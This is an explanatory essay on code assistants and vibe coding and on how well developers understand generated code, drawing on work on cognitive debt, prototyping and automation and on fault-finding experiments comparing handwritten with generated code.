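# Code assistants for prototypes and for production: how well developers understand the code they accept

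## Prototypes, production code and understanding

A code assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code, uses a language model to write or change code on request. These tools produce working code faster than most people can read it, so a developer can now have a program that runs correctly without being able to explain how it works. How much that matters depends partly on whether the program is, for example, a demonstration for a single meeting or a university's student registration system.

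### Three forms of assistance

Suppose a developer is building a small feature for that university, a page where a student presses a button to join a course with thirty places.

With completion, the developer types in an editor and the assistant proposes the rest of the line or the next few lines. For example, the developer writes the name of a function, "enrol", and its inputs, a student and a course. The assistant proposes the body, and the developer accepts it with a keystroke. The developer has already decided that the function should exist and which file it belongs in.

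In a chat, the developer asks for a function that enrols a student if the course has room, then copies the answer into the project. The model designs the body of the function, but the developer still has to work out what to ask for, where the code goes and how it connects to the database.

To carry out a single instruction, such as "let students enrol in courses", an agent searches the project, edits several files, adds a database table, runs the program and fixes any errors. The developer writes the request and judges the result, but may not read the changes.

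A feature of this size is well within an agent's reach in late 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, expresses their ability as a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the agent is expected to complete half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were rapidly improving at the abilities that matter for AI research and development, and that those abilities were getting harder to measure.

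Agents make it easy to accept code without reading it, a habit that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named vibe coding in February 2025. People have since used the term more broadly. In *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and proposed two definitions. The minimum definition requires only that a developer states intent in ordinary language and steers a model through rounds of revision. The stricter one, which follows Karpathy, adds that the developer reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects it mainly by how it behaves. Only the stricter definition bears on understanding, since a developer can meet the minimum one and still check every line.

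### What structuring involves

Structuring means deciding how a program divides into parts, what each part is responsible for, how data moves between them and what happens when something fails. Even the enrolment button calls for a fair number of such decisions:

- Which part of the program enforces the limit of thirty? If only the page in the student's browser checks it, anyone who sends the request by another route gets past it.
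- Does the program keep a running total of enrolled students, or count the enrolment records each time? A running total is quick to read but can drift out of step with the records.
- What happens when two students press the button for the last place at the same moment?
- Who may enrol whom? A tutor might need to do it on a student's behalf.
- If the program saves the enrolment but the confirmation email fails, is the student in the course?
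- When a student leaves, does the program delete the record or mark it as ended? Whoever calculates fees next year will care.
- What does a second press of the button do?

Suppose the developer gives the job to an agent, opens the page, presses the button and sees "You are enrolled". The number of students goes from 12 to 13. The screen looks right, so the developer accepts the code. That code contains some answer to every question on the list, if only by default, but the developer chose none of those answers and may not know there were choices to make.

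Suppose a course has 30 places and one is left. The code reads the number of enrolled students, checks that it is below 30 and then saves a new record. If two requests arrive a few milliseconds apart, both can read 29, pass the check and save, leaving the course with 31 students. One person testing on one laptop will almost never see this happen.

The agent may well have guarded against this problem, and many developers who write every line by hand have not. But a developer who looked only at the program's output on screen cannot tell whether the code guards against it. Deciding where to put the check would at least have given them an occasion to ask. There are competing theories of why writing code might build understanding in this way.

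### Throwaway, growing and in production

A throwaway prototype lasts days or weeks. A developer might spend an afternoon building a course enrolment page with invented students and courses, to find out whether students understand the word "waitlist". If the page overfills a course, someone restarts it. Once the developer has the answer, they can delete the code, and any parts nobody understood no longer matter.

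Production code has real users and stays in use for years, often longer than the people who first built it stay in their jobs. For example, thousands of students depend on a university's enrolment system at once during enrolment week, and a mistake can expose their records or leave someone without a place on a course they need to graduate. Somebody has to find the fault, fix it without breaking anything else and then add next year's rules.

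Some prototypes fall between throwaway code and production code because their makers mean to develop them further. At first, such a prototype may look exactly like a throwaway one. Its few early users know it is unfinished and forgive a good deal, so early failures do little harm. Flaws in the first version do more harm later, because each new feature depends on the decisions in that version, including those that nobody consciously made.

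The sources that Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed report vibe coding for prototyping more often than for production, but this count doesn't show how much generated code ends up in production. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, most of them articles by working developers. One argues that a shallower understanding is acceptable for short-lived code. Another considers what could go wrong, and lists identity checks, payments, data deletion and changes to a live database as areas that need a human owner. Judging code by its lifespan can conflict with judging it by its risk. For example, a two-week trial with real students' personal data is short-lived, but a mistake in it could still do harm.

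*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes student teams in an entrepreneurship course who spent a semester building products from prototypes and wanted quick feedback on their ideas. By week eight, one team had stalled because simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. This is one teacher's account of one team, with no comparison team that worked without AI, and student projects failed in similar ways long before code assistants. It does show that a team can easily mistake a lack of understanding for messy code.

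### Technical debt, cognitive debt and skill

The students thought they had technical debt, meaning shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 for teams that save time by shipping immature code and then face more work later. Storey thinks the students mainly had cognitive debt, which is a lack of understanding in people. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) says a team has cognitive debt when nobody on it can confidently explain how the system works or predict what a change will do.

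Technical debt and cognitive debt can each exist without the other. If the limit of thirty appears in four places in the enrolment code, that is technical debt, even if the whole team knows about all four. A tidier version might have one check and a lock that makes simultaneous requests wait their turn, but if nobody remembers what the lock is for, a developer may remove it because it slows the page down. Cleaning up code, which assistants do increasingly well, helps with technical debt but may leave cognitive debt untouched. Storey thinks AI could reduce technical debt while cognitive debt accumulates faster. She adds intent debt, meaning goals and reasons that nobody wrote down. A one-line note explaining the lock would have reduced the intent debt in this example.

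Tavantzis and colleagues define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their present or future work requires. The same lack of understanding can therefore be a large debt or hardly any, depending on what work comes next. A developer who never reads the code for the throwaway page has almost no debt, but if the university adopts that page, the debt grows even though the code hasn't changed. Not every developer needs to know everything, provided that someone on the team can fill the gap when it matters.

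Developers relied on libraries (packages of ready-made code) that they did not fully understand, and copied solutions from websites, long before AI. Storey acknowledges this, as do Tavantzis and colleagues, and both say that what is new is the speed and scale. The practitioner accounts are weaker support for that claim than their number suggests, because many respond to a blog post that Storey published in February 2026, and Storey also co-wrote the review that collected them. Tavantzis and colleagues did leave out posts that merely restated her position, but they do not try to estimate how common the problem is.

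Understanding a particular program can also be confused with having a skill that transfers to the next one. An experienced developer who could write the enrolment feature in an afternoon, but has never read the agent's version, has the skill but not the understanding. A beginner who has read that version line by line may be able to explain all of it without knowing how to prevent double bookings in a library system. Some researchers use "cognitive debt" for a decline in people's abilities or mental engagement, as in a study that recorded the brain activity of students writing essays with ChatGPT. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, instead focus on cases where a person understands a given system less well than a specific task requires. A quiz on a newly learned library and a test on code that someone produced ten minutes ago can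 both be called comprehension tests, but a poor result on one does not imply a poor result on the other.

### How researchers measure comprehension

Comprehension is a developer's ability to explain what code does and why, find faults in it and predict the effect of a change. Nobody can observe this ability directly, so experimenters give developers tasks and infer it from the results.

The obvious way to measure how well developers understand code is to ask them questions about it. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to a sports web application of 3,818 lines, then gave them eight questions worth 15 points in all. Seven were multiple choice, on topics such as the purpose of a group of functions or which files a given change would involve. The eighth was an open question about how three functions worked together when a user updated a profile. With multiple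 choice, students could guess or recognise an answer that they could not have produced. A short quiz also tests only what its writers thought to include, so it might not reveal that someone who knows where every function is has no idea why the program is structured that way.

Predicting the effect of a change is harder. Qiao and colleagues asked how the application would behave differently if someone removed a particular block of code. This comes close to what Storey says a team in cognitive debt cannot do, but it was worth only 4 of the 15 points. The experimenter also chose the block in advance, whereas in real work much of the difficulty is realising that a distant part of the program depends on the line a developer is about to delete.

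Oertel and colleagues planted faults instead. Their participants wrote short pieces of Java, some with a chat assistant and some without. The experimenter then altered the code, for instance by changing a number by one or reversing a condition, and recorded how many alterations each participant found and how long it took. The task is the same whoever wrote the code, and it is simple to mark. But participants could spot a changed line by remembering the original, and some said they had. The faults were also small alterations within a single function. A fault that lets two students take the last place is different, because every line does what it appears to do but the necessary protection is missing.

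Asking people to extend or repair a program is the measure of comprehension closest to real maintenance. It used to be fair evidence of understanding because changing a program correctly was hard without it. Qiao and colleagues argue that assistants may break this link. If participants can use an agent for the repair, a passing test shows that the developer and the agent could do the job together. If they can't, the result still reflects general skill and some lucky trial and error as well as understanding of the program.

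The easiest way to measure understanding is to ask people to rate their own, as Oertel and colleagues did on a scale of 1 to 5. Self-ratings capture how sure people feel, which affects whether they are willing to change the code, but miss misunderstandings they are unaware of. Storey cites research in which people who adopted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the answers were wrong. If this also happens in programming, self-ratings will be least reliable for the developers who read the code least.

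Wyrich and colleagues (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, catalogued 95 studies from 1979 to 2019 and found none that examined how comprehension affects anything else. It is plausible that a better score on these measures leads to safer maintenance, but researchers mostly assume it. Oertel and colleagues reviewed the same 95 studies and found none that measured how well participants understood their own code.

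The design of an experiment matters as much as the test. In a between-subjects experiment, each participant works either with or without the assistant, and the researchers compare the groups. In a crossover experiment, each participant works both with and without the assistant, on different tasks, in an order that varies from person to person. A between-subjects experiment can mislead if one group happens to contain better programmers, and only 6 of the 25 such experiments in the catalogue balanced their groups by skill or experience.

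A crossover study compares each person with themselves, but what they learn in one round can affect the next. Someone who has just taken a comprehension test will read the next piece of code more carefully. Oertel and colleagues therefore put all the programming before any of the testing, and told participants at the start that the study was about code quality and efficiency. Qiao and colleagues also had each student work under both conditions, in the same application, but always without Copilot first. They varied the order of the features, but the students still began the Copilot round with half an hour's experience of the code, which could have raised their second comprehension score regardless of Copilot's effect.

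## Why accepting code unstructured might cost understanding

The argument that developers lose understanding when they accept code they did not structure has five steps:

1. Structuring a program forces a developer to make decisions.
2. Making those decisions builds a mental model, the picture of a program's parts and behaviour that a developer carries in the head.
3. A code assistant can make the decisions instead, so the developer receives answers to questions they may never have asked.
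4. Passing tests and a working screen remove the pressure to find out what those answers were.
5. The cost appears when somebody has to change the code.

Storey's article on technical, cognitive and intent debt (*ACM Queue*, May 2026) comes closest to making the whole argument. Most parts of the argument are decades older than code assistants, and the evidence for them is uneven. Some parts rest on laboratory experiments with words or pictures, and others on one programmer's experience of a few projects.

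### Learning by deciding

The classic source for the first two steps is Peter Naur's essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). Naur argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in Ryle's sense can do a thing well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

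Naur thought a programmer's theory goes beyond the documentation in three ways. The programmer can say which part of the real world each part of the program deals with, and why each part is the way it is. When somebody asks for a change, the programmer can also see how the new requirement resembles something the program already does.

Suppose the university from the enrolment example now wants a waitlist. A developer who chose to give each enrolment record a status, "active" or "ended", may see at once that "waiting" can be a third. They will also know that the code that counts students against the limit of thirty must skip waiting records. A developer who never made that choice might add a separate table of waiting students with its own checks. Both versions work in a demonstration, but the separate table makes it easier for a student to be both enrolled and on the waitlist.

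Naur had seen something similar happen to a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One group had written it, and another wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. The second group had the annotated program, extensive written design discussion and advice from the original authors. In several major cases they still proposed patches that ignored the compiler's existing facilities, which the documentation discussed at length. The original authors spotted these cases instantly and suggested simpler solutions that fitted the structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made that structure useless.

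If Naur was right, reading generated code carefully won't fully replace having designed it. But his evidence is two anecdotes, and neither separates the effect of making design decisions from the effect of spending time with the code. The programmers who wrote the compiler had spent far longer with it than the newcomers had. In the other case, a monitoring system of about 200,000 lines, the programmers who diagnosed faults relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew, but they had worked on the system full time for years, starting while it was still being designed.

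Psychologists have studied the effect of producing an answer separately from the effect of spending time with it, at least for simple material. People remember an answer better if they produce it than if they read it, which is called the generation effect. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found an average effect of 0.40, a moderate size. Many of the tasks were small, such as filling in the missing letters of a word. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* summarises a later meta-analysis, which found that the effect was about half as large when different people did the generating and the reading than when the same people did both. One possible reason is that people who do both give the easy items less attention.

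Chen and colleagues think the effect can reverse when a learner has to hold many connected things in mind at once. In one set of experiments, novices learned geometry formulae better by generating them, but learned to solve problems with the formulae better by studying worked solutions. More expert learners did better by generating in both cases. A program also has many connected parts. For example, how it stores an enrolment affects how it counts places and what happens when a student leaves. So step 2, the claim that deciding builds the mental model, has better support for experienced developers than for beginners, who may learn more from a good example than from struggling to invent one. But the novices in those experiments studied the examples, whereas a beginner who accepts code unread does not study it or produce a solution.

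### Handing the decisions over

When an agent builds the enrolment feature, the developer gets a structure that may be better than one they would have come up with, but they don't do the work of choosing it. Storey argues that even someone who writes messy code by hand builds a partial mental model, because the effort forces them to work out what the code is meant to do. Her argument is reasoning from experience, and later experiments test it more directly.

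Research on cognitive offloading, the use of a tool to reduce the mental work in a task, gives some indirect support. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 students copy patterns of 12 pictures on a tablet. The students could see the original or their copy, but not both at once, and half had to wait two seconds each time they wanted to see the original. Those who didn't have to wait looked more often and memorised less. They finished a pattern in 49 seconds on average, compared with 55 for the others, excluding the waiting time. In a surprise memory test, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 7.1 for the others.

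That is a modest loss, and remembering where a picture of a kettle went is very different from knowing why a program locks a database record. In another experiment, which may matter more for programming, the researchers forced some students to offload as much as possible but told them that a memory test was coming. These students made up for nearly all of the loss. A developer who expects to maintain the code might likewise learn a good deal from what an agent wrote. The danger would then be handing over the work without intending to learn it, which is natural with a prototype. According to *Get the unbalance right*, a 2026 paper on offloading, people also tend to offload more than they need to, and even more if they were allowed to offload earlier.

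Storey distinguishes offloading from cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny. A developer who decides that the server must enforce the limit of thirty and then asks an assistant to write the database query is offloading, while one who asks for enrolment and accepts whatever limit-checking comes back has surrendered the decision. Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the effects. Storey quotes Simon Willison, a well-known programmer, who had been prompting whole features into existence without reviewing them. He got lost in his own projects and had no firm mental model of what they could do.

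In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that operators learn how a process behaves only by controlling it and seeing the results. They also need time to form a picture of its current state, so operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early. An operator who only watches an automatic system has less of this knowledge, but must still take over when the system fails, which is when the job is hardest. Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor automated plants had often run them by hand, and had skills that their successors wouldn't have. Many senior developers who now supervise agents are in the same position.

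Bainbridge's argument about operators applies best to developers in emergencies, such as when an enrolment system fails on the first day of enrolment week. A chemical reaction continues while the operator thinks, but code stays as it is, so a developer can usually spend a morning reading it before changing it.

### Why developers may not go back and look

A developer who skipped the decisions could still recover them by reading the code, but *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, May 2026) explains why they might not. Without AI, a developer who wants to make a substantial change to unfamiliar code has to understand it first, or they will probably fail. Spinellis calls this a control gate. The gate is missing when a developer reviews an AI-generated change that has already passed the automated tests, because nothing objective stops someone who has misunderstood the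 change from approving it.

The reviewer then has to judge their own understanding, which people do badly. Spinellis cites research on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overrated how well they could explain everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers. He also thinks faults in generated code are harder to spot than human ones, because a language model produces plausible text even when it is wrong. These are good reasons to expect trouble in code review, but most of the studies behind them are not about code review. Writing code by hand did not guarantee understanding either, since programmers could always change a line, run the program and try again until it worked. Spinellis accepts this and distinguishes such "hacking" from programming.

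Companies can require people to review code, but they can't easily make them think about it. Bainbridge noticed this problem in control rooms, where managers made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, yet operators could write down the numbers without noticing what they were.

Tests help, but Osmani (2026) points out in *Comprehension Debt* that nobody can write one for behaviour they haven't thought to specify. A test might confirm that the enrolment page rejects a thirty-first student. It would still pass if two students could take the last place at the same moment, and a developer who never considered that possibility wouldn't notice that a test for it was missing. Osmani adds that if an agent changes how a program behaves and updates hundreds of tests to match, a clean run confirms that the code and the tests agree, but somebody still has to judge whether the new behaviour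 is right.

Some developers propose reviewing a detailed specification instead of the code. Osmani replies that two engineers working from the same specification will build systems that behave differently in many small ways, and that a specification detailed enough to prevent this would more or less be the program. Handwritten code has the same gaps, but if steps 1 and 2 hold, its author had more chances to notice them.

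### When the bill arrives

People usually describe what happens next with Cunningham's debt metaphor, but it fits unread code less well than they assume. Cunningham (1992) warned in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* that too much immature code would make a program "unmasterable", with each programmer confined to a small part of it. In a 2009 video, transcribed in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he said that many people had misread him as defending careless code. He meant that a team should write code that reflects its current understanding as well as it can, even if that understanding is partial. The team releases the program, learns from its use and then rewrites the code to match what it now knows. The interest on the debt is the time everyone loses until then because the code doesn't match the team's understanding.

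In Cunningham's version of technical debt, the team has learned things that its code doesn't yet reflect, so rewriting the code removes the debt. A developer who accepts code unread has a program they don't yet understand. Tidying the code can't give them that understanding, so they have to study the program instead.

Storey argues that her three debts make one another worse. If nobody wrote down the purpose of a system, new team members can't form an accurate mental model of it. People with a poor model make poor changes, which make the system harder for the next person to understand. She thinks teams should record their reasons when they make a decision, because the reasons can be hard or impossible to recover later. With generated code, there may be no reasons to recover. If an agent chose to delete old enrolment records and no person knew there was a choice, the university never had a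 reason for deleting them. Storey proposes a model of how the debts interact but doesn't measure how strong the links are.

The harm from not understanding code may appear quite soon. Fowler says in *Technical Debt* that teams who trade design quality for speed stop gaining from it within weeks rather than months. His estimate is about messy code and may not apply to poorly understood code, though the student team Storey described did get stuck after seven or eight weeks. By either timeline, a prototype that really lasts only two weeks could avoid the harm entirely.

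### Throwing one away

Software engineers argued about how to use prototypes long before AI could write them. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) told teams building a new kind of system to plan to throw the first one away, since they would end up doing so anyway. He explains, in a passage reproduced in inkdroid's *Plan One To Throw Away*, that even the best planning can't get such a system right the first time. A team that follows this advice mostly avoids the problem in step 5, because nobody has to change the discarded code.

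Brooks later took the advice back, calling it "too simplistic" in the book's twentieth-anniversary edition, which C2 Wiki's *Plan To Throw One Away* quotes. He had assumed the waterfall model, in which a team specifies a whole system, then builds it, then tests it. A team that builds and tries a system in small steps never has one complete first version to discard. Many people now work this way with agents, which makes step 5 harder to avoid because some of the earliest code is likely to survive.

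*Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) compared seven teams at the University of California, Los Angeles, that built the same small application, of between 2,000 and 4,000 instructions. Four teams wrote specifications first and three built a prototype first. The prototyping teams' products performed about as well as the specifying teams' and took roughly 40% less code and 45% less effort. They scored higher for ease of use and learning, but somewhat lower for functionality and robustness. The specifying teams produced more coherent designs and software that was easier to integrate.

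With only seven teams, one unusually good group could have shifted these averages a lot. The pattern is still believable, and it fits the view that prototypes help a team learn about its users while specifications help with structure. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) reported that most writers by then accepted the experiment's main conclusion and generally recommended mixing prototypes and specifications to suit the situation.

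Berry and Wing (1984) suggested in *Specifying and Prototyping* that both methods might work because a team starting on the final implementation is thinking carefully about the problem for the second time. Teams in 1984 wrote their prototypes by hand, so they could hardly avoid the first round of thinking, whereas a developer who generates a prototype with a code assistant can skip much of it. If Berry and Wing were right, a team gets this benefit from a generated prototype only when someone works through the problem while making it.

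Turning a prototype into a product isn't new either, and it can work well. EDP Analyzer's *Developing Systems by Prototyping* (1981) observed that the first working version of a program often became the final one. Cunningham's own product, which kept accounts for investors, grew out of a working prototype. His team rewrote the mature parts many times, and each member stayed generally familiar with all of the product's source code, roughly four megabytes including libraries from outside suppliers. This is one programmer's report on his own small team, but it shows that a team can safely keep a prototype and continue learning its code instead of throwing it away.

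### Cutting corners without knowing it

Cito and Bork (2025), in *Lost in Code Generation*, think AI has made people less aware of what their prototypes lack, and that this matters more than the change in speed. Engineers who built prototypes in the past generally knew what they had left undone, such as checking users' input or securing the program. They might still release a prototype too early, but they had some idea of what needed fixing. Many people who now build software by prompting have no technical training, so a program that runs and looks professional seems finished to them. Cito and Bork describe this as a conscious trade-off turning into an unconscious risk, and some failures of released prototypes are examples of it.

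Cito and Bork present no evidence of how much earlier engineers knew about their own code, and those engineers could easily have forgotten many of the shortcuts they took in a demonstration. Their claim is most convincing for people who can't program, but many of those people would have built nothing without an assistant, so they haven't lost any understanding. The loss described in the five-step argument applies more directly to professionals who could have made the decisions themselves and didn't. Cito and Bork include these professionals too, and mention teams that inherit generated fragments without knowing what a colleague asked for. They exclude large, regulated and safety-critical systems, where they think established reviews and standards remain essential.

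Cito and Bork's remedy is to recover software models from finished code. A software model (unrelated to a language model) is a simplified description of a program, such as a diagram of its data or of the order in which things happen. Engineers traditionally drew these models before programming. Cito and Bork would have tools extract them afterwards, at natural pauses such as just before release or when a prototype gains real users.

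Their example is a subscription service that passes customers' requests to an outside AI company and pays for each one. A recovered model traces a request from login to the outside call, with a link to the code behind each step. It might show that the program checks for a paid subscription only in the customer's browser, where an attacker can bypass the check. This is only an observation about the code, and the idea that customers ought to pay is still a guess. The creator then confirms or rejects the proposed rule that the server must check the subscription before every outside call. Once the rule is confirmed, other tools can test the code against it and give an agent a specific fault to repair.

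This would restore some of the pressure that, according to step 4, has gone, because the creator would have to answer a question they could ignore while the screen worked. Naur would have doubted that it could achieve much, since he held that nobody can rebuild a program's theory from its documents alone. Cito and Bork agree in part, accepting that reasons that left no trace in the code are lost and that a neat diagram can make an accident look like a design. But someone can learn that an important check is in the wrong place without having anything close to a complete theory of the program. Cito and Bork haven't yet tested whether the method works, but they propose comparing it with ordinary code review, with experts, junior developers and people who don't program as participants.

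### The case that understanding is becoming unnecessary

One objection is to step 5, the claim that not understanding code becomes a problem when it must change. On this view, generated code is another layer beneath the developer's own work, and a developer can change a program safely without knowing the layer below as long as that layer works as specified. Almost nobody who writes Python or Java reads the machine instructions that eventually run. Programmers once wrote these instructions by hand, but when compilers took over, software kept growing and people stopped worrying about what they no longer knew. Most programs also depend on libraries that their developers have never opened.

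The comparison works better for some generated code than for the rest. A compiler implements a published language, and it has many users who have already run into its faults and people whose job is to fix them. Developers also keep and edit the source code rather than the compiler's output, whereas with an agent they usually keep and edit the output. A generated function that converts dates could well be as safe to ignore as a library, but code for the university's enrolment rules has one user and no outside maintainer. Researchers could test this by following generated modules for a year and counting how often someone had to open one to make a change or find a fault. If that happened about as rarely as it does with compilers, step 5 would fail for those modules.

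A second objection is that, for any developer on a large project, most of the code is somebody else's. Storey herself cites research from the 1980s in which no single developer understood a whole system. New employees take over programs whose developers left years ago, and they cope. This counts against step 2 if the step means that people must make the decisions themselves to get a usable mental model, because they can evidently also build one by reading the code, fixing faults and asking questions.

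Developers have been able to ask the colleagues who wrote a program about it, at least until those colleagues leave. Naur thought newcomers could take over a program's theory only by working closely with people who already had it. If everyone accepted the code unread, there may never have been such a person. An experiment could ask developers to make the same change in equivalent programs. Some would have inherited their program from a human author who answers questions, while others would have accepted theirs from an agent they could question. If both groups did equally well, it would matter little whether a person had ever made the decisions behind the code.

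Defenders of quick prototypes can also argue that fewer decisions are worth making than step 1 implies. Spending a week on how a waitlist handles simultaneous requests is of little use if students don't know what a waitlist is. A team that generates four versions in a day and shows them to students may understand the problem better than a team that carefully structures one. Naur's own list begins with how a program relates to the world, and Cunningham thought rushing software out to get some experience with it was a good idea. On this view, fast generation shifts what a team learns towards its users, and the team can structure the final version once it knows what to build.

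This seems right for throwaway prototypes. It is less clear for prototypes that a team means to develop further, since the team can't learn how the program stores students' records by watching them use a page. A modern version of the 1984 experiment could test it. Some teams would generate and try out several prototypes before building a product, and others would spend the same time on its design. A few months later, the researchers would ask both groups for an unexpected change, and check how well the change went and how well each product suited its users.

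The most far-reaching objection is that agents can explain and maintain the code themselves. Unlike a colleague, an agent can read a whole project in minutes and answer questions about it at any hour. That weakens step 4, because a developer who can recover a decision in thirty seconds hardly needs pressure to do so. In a follow-up post, Storey (2026) allows that AI, used deliberately, may make this kind of thinking more visible. In her article, she also warns that generated explanations can make a team seem to understand code when it doesn't. Researchers can check which of these happens by letting developers question an agent about a program and then asking them to predict the effect of a change without the agent.

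If agents also do the maintenance, perhaps nobody needs to understand the code, and step 5 loses its force. Naur's essay supports this view more than one might expect, even though he believed that only people could hold a program's theory. His reason was that nobody can write down rules for seeing how a new demand resembles an old one, just as nobody can write them for recognising a face. But computers have since learned to recognise faces from examples, without written rules, so his argument doesn't rule out an agent seeing the waitlist as a third status. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics had hoped to find in Naur the idea that a program's structure reflects the theory behind it. If that is even partly true, an agent can pick up some of the theory by reading the code.

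Naur also advised teams to discard a program once everyone who understood it had gone, and to solve the problem afresh. In 1985 that meant months of work, but an agent can now do much of it quickly. Storey lists having an agent reimplement a feature as one way to rebuild understanding. She also reports the view that developers can do without this knowledge, much as managers have always had to trust people whose work they couldn't check in detail.

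Osmani (2026), in *The Intent Debt*, replies that agents can't supply goals and reasons that nobody recorded. If the university hasn't decided whether final-year students should go to the front of the waitlist, neither an agent nor a developer who knew every line could find the answer in the code. Osmani's point shows that somebody must understand what the system is for, but leaves open whether anyone must understand how it works inside. Storey concedes that people may not need to know the implementation details. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much detail people need to understand, and the answer could well change as agents improve.

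Bainbridge's argument is harder to answer because it gets stronger as automation improves. If an agent handles 99 faults out of 100, the one it can't handle goes to a developer who has had little practice and doesn't know how the system works. The developer may not be able to rebuild the system in the middle of enrolment week, with thousands of students' records in the old format. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but the problems Bainbridge described remained.

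Short trials can't settle this, since the failures that matter most may be rare. Researchers would need to follow production systems for a year or more. Some teams would judge changes only by how the program behaves. Others would follow a rule suggested by Storey (2026) that at least one person must fully understand each generated change before release. The researchers would compare failed changes and outages, and count how often people had to take over from an agent and how long each takeover lasted. If takeovers were short or almost never happened, the case for understanding the code would be weak for systems of that kind. A few very long takeovers would support Bainbridge's argument, even if the teams that didn't read the code had been faster in every ordinary week.

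## Experiments on code that developers generated themselves

Following production teams for a year would be slow and expensive. Researchers can test the earlier steps of the argument much more easily by having people write one program, generate another and then show how well they know each. In these experiments, people generally knew the generated code less well. The difference was often modest, and its size depended on what the researchers asked and whether people could look at the code while they answered.

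### Faults in written, generated and unseen code

Oertel and colleagues analysed how 35 students, university staff and professional developers searched for planted faults in code. The study used three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order. Each participant solved one task by hand and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. Both of their programs had to pass a set of tests before they could move on. They then looked for four planted faults in each of these programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

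| | Written by hand | Generated | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Length of the whole search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Average time per fault found | 37.1 s | 60.4 s | 108.5 s |
| Modelled time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

A few very slow searches pull up the plain averages. The modelled times come from a statistical analysis that gives extreme values less weight and allows for differences between people and tasks. In that analysis, participants took 22% less time per fault in code they had written than in code they had generated. The uncertainty range runs from 1% to 38%, so the real difference could be trivial or substantial. The evidence about unseen code is much firmer. A fault there took about 2.7 times as long to find as one in handwritten code. (One sentence in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round.)

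So the generated code was closer to handwritten code than to code written by a stranger. People who prompt for a program, test it and get it corrected evidently learn a lot about it. The assistant's weakness may have helped, because it gave participants errors to notice and fix. It was a fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the researchers gave it only the description of the grade calculator, its first version was wrong in all ten attempts. Five participants said that their own mistakes while programming had shown them where to look for faults later. Users have fewer chances to learn this way when an agent succeeds the first time, although Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model might also write code closer to what a developer expects, which would make it easier to follow.

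The researchers also checked how much of each person's final code came from the assistant, and how much of the task description they had copied into their prompts. People who took more of their code from the assistant or copied more of the description took longer to find faults, especially if they did both. This analysis was unplanned. Participants also chose how to work, so the difference may have arisen because weaker programmers copied more.

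Few participants seem to have used the time they saved to check the code. Screen recordings show that 27 ran the test suite on their generated code and 25 ran it on their handwritten code. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One explained, "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Step 4 of the argument predicts this, though about as many participants tested their generated code as their handwritten code.

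Each additional point in self-rated understanding, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 20% less time per fault. However, 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings said they understood both of their programs equally well.

### Ten minutes saved, thirty seconds lost

Participants spent an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds programming by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the assistant. Generating the code therefore saved them just over ten minutes, while the later search for faults took thirty seconds longer. On time alone, the assistant was well worth using. A developer could do twenty such searches, each thirty seconds slower, before using up the time saved, and would presumably get faster with practice.

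Participants also missed more of the four faults in each program when the code was generated, an average of 0.80 compared with 0.46 in handwritten code. That is about one extra missed fault for every three programs. Subtracting the extra search time leaves 9 minutes 40 seconds of the time saved. Each extra missed fault would have to add about 28 minutes of work on average to cancel that saving.

A missed fault may do no harm in a throwaway prototype, but in production it can take up more time than the 28 minutes saved. If a program sends a few hundred customers the wrong invoice, for example, somebody will need longer than that to correct the mistake, even if they notice it the same day. However, the experimenter put four faults in each program, and code of this length would usually have fewer. A developer would then miss fewer, and each would have to take up more time to cancel the saving.

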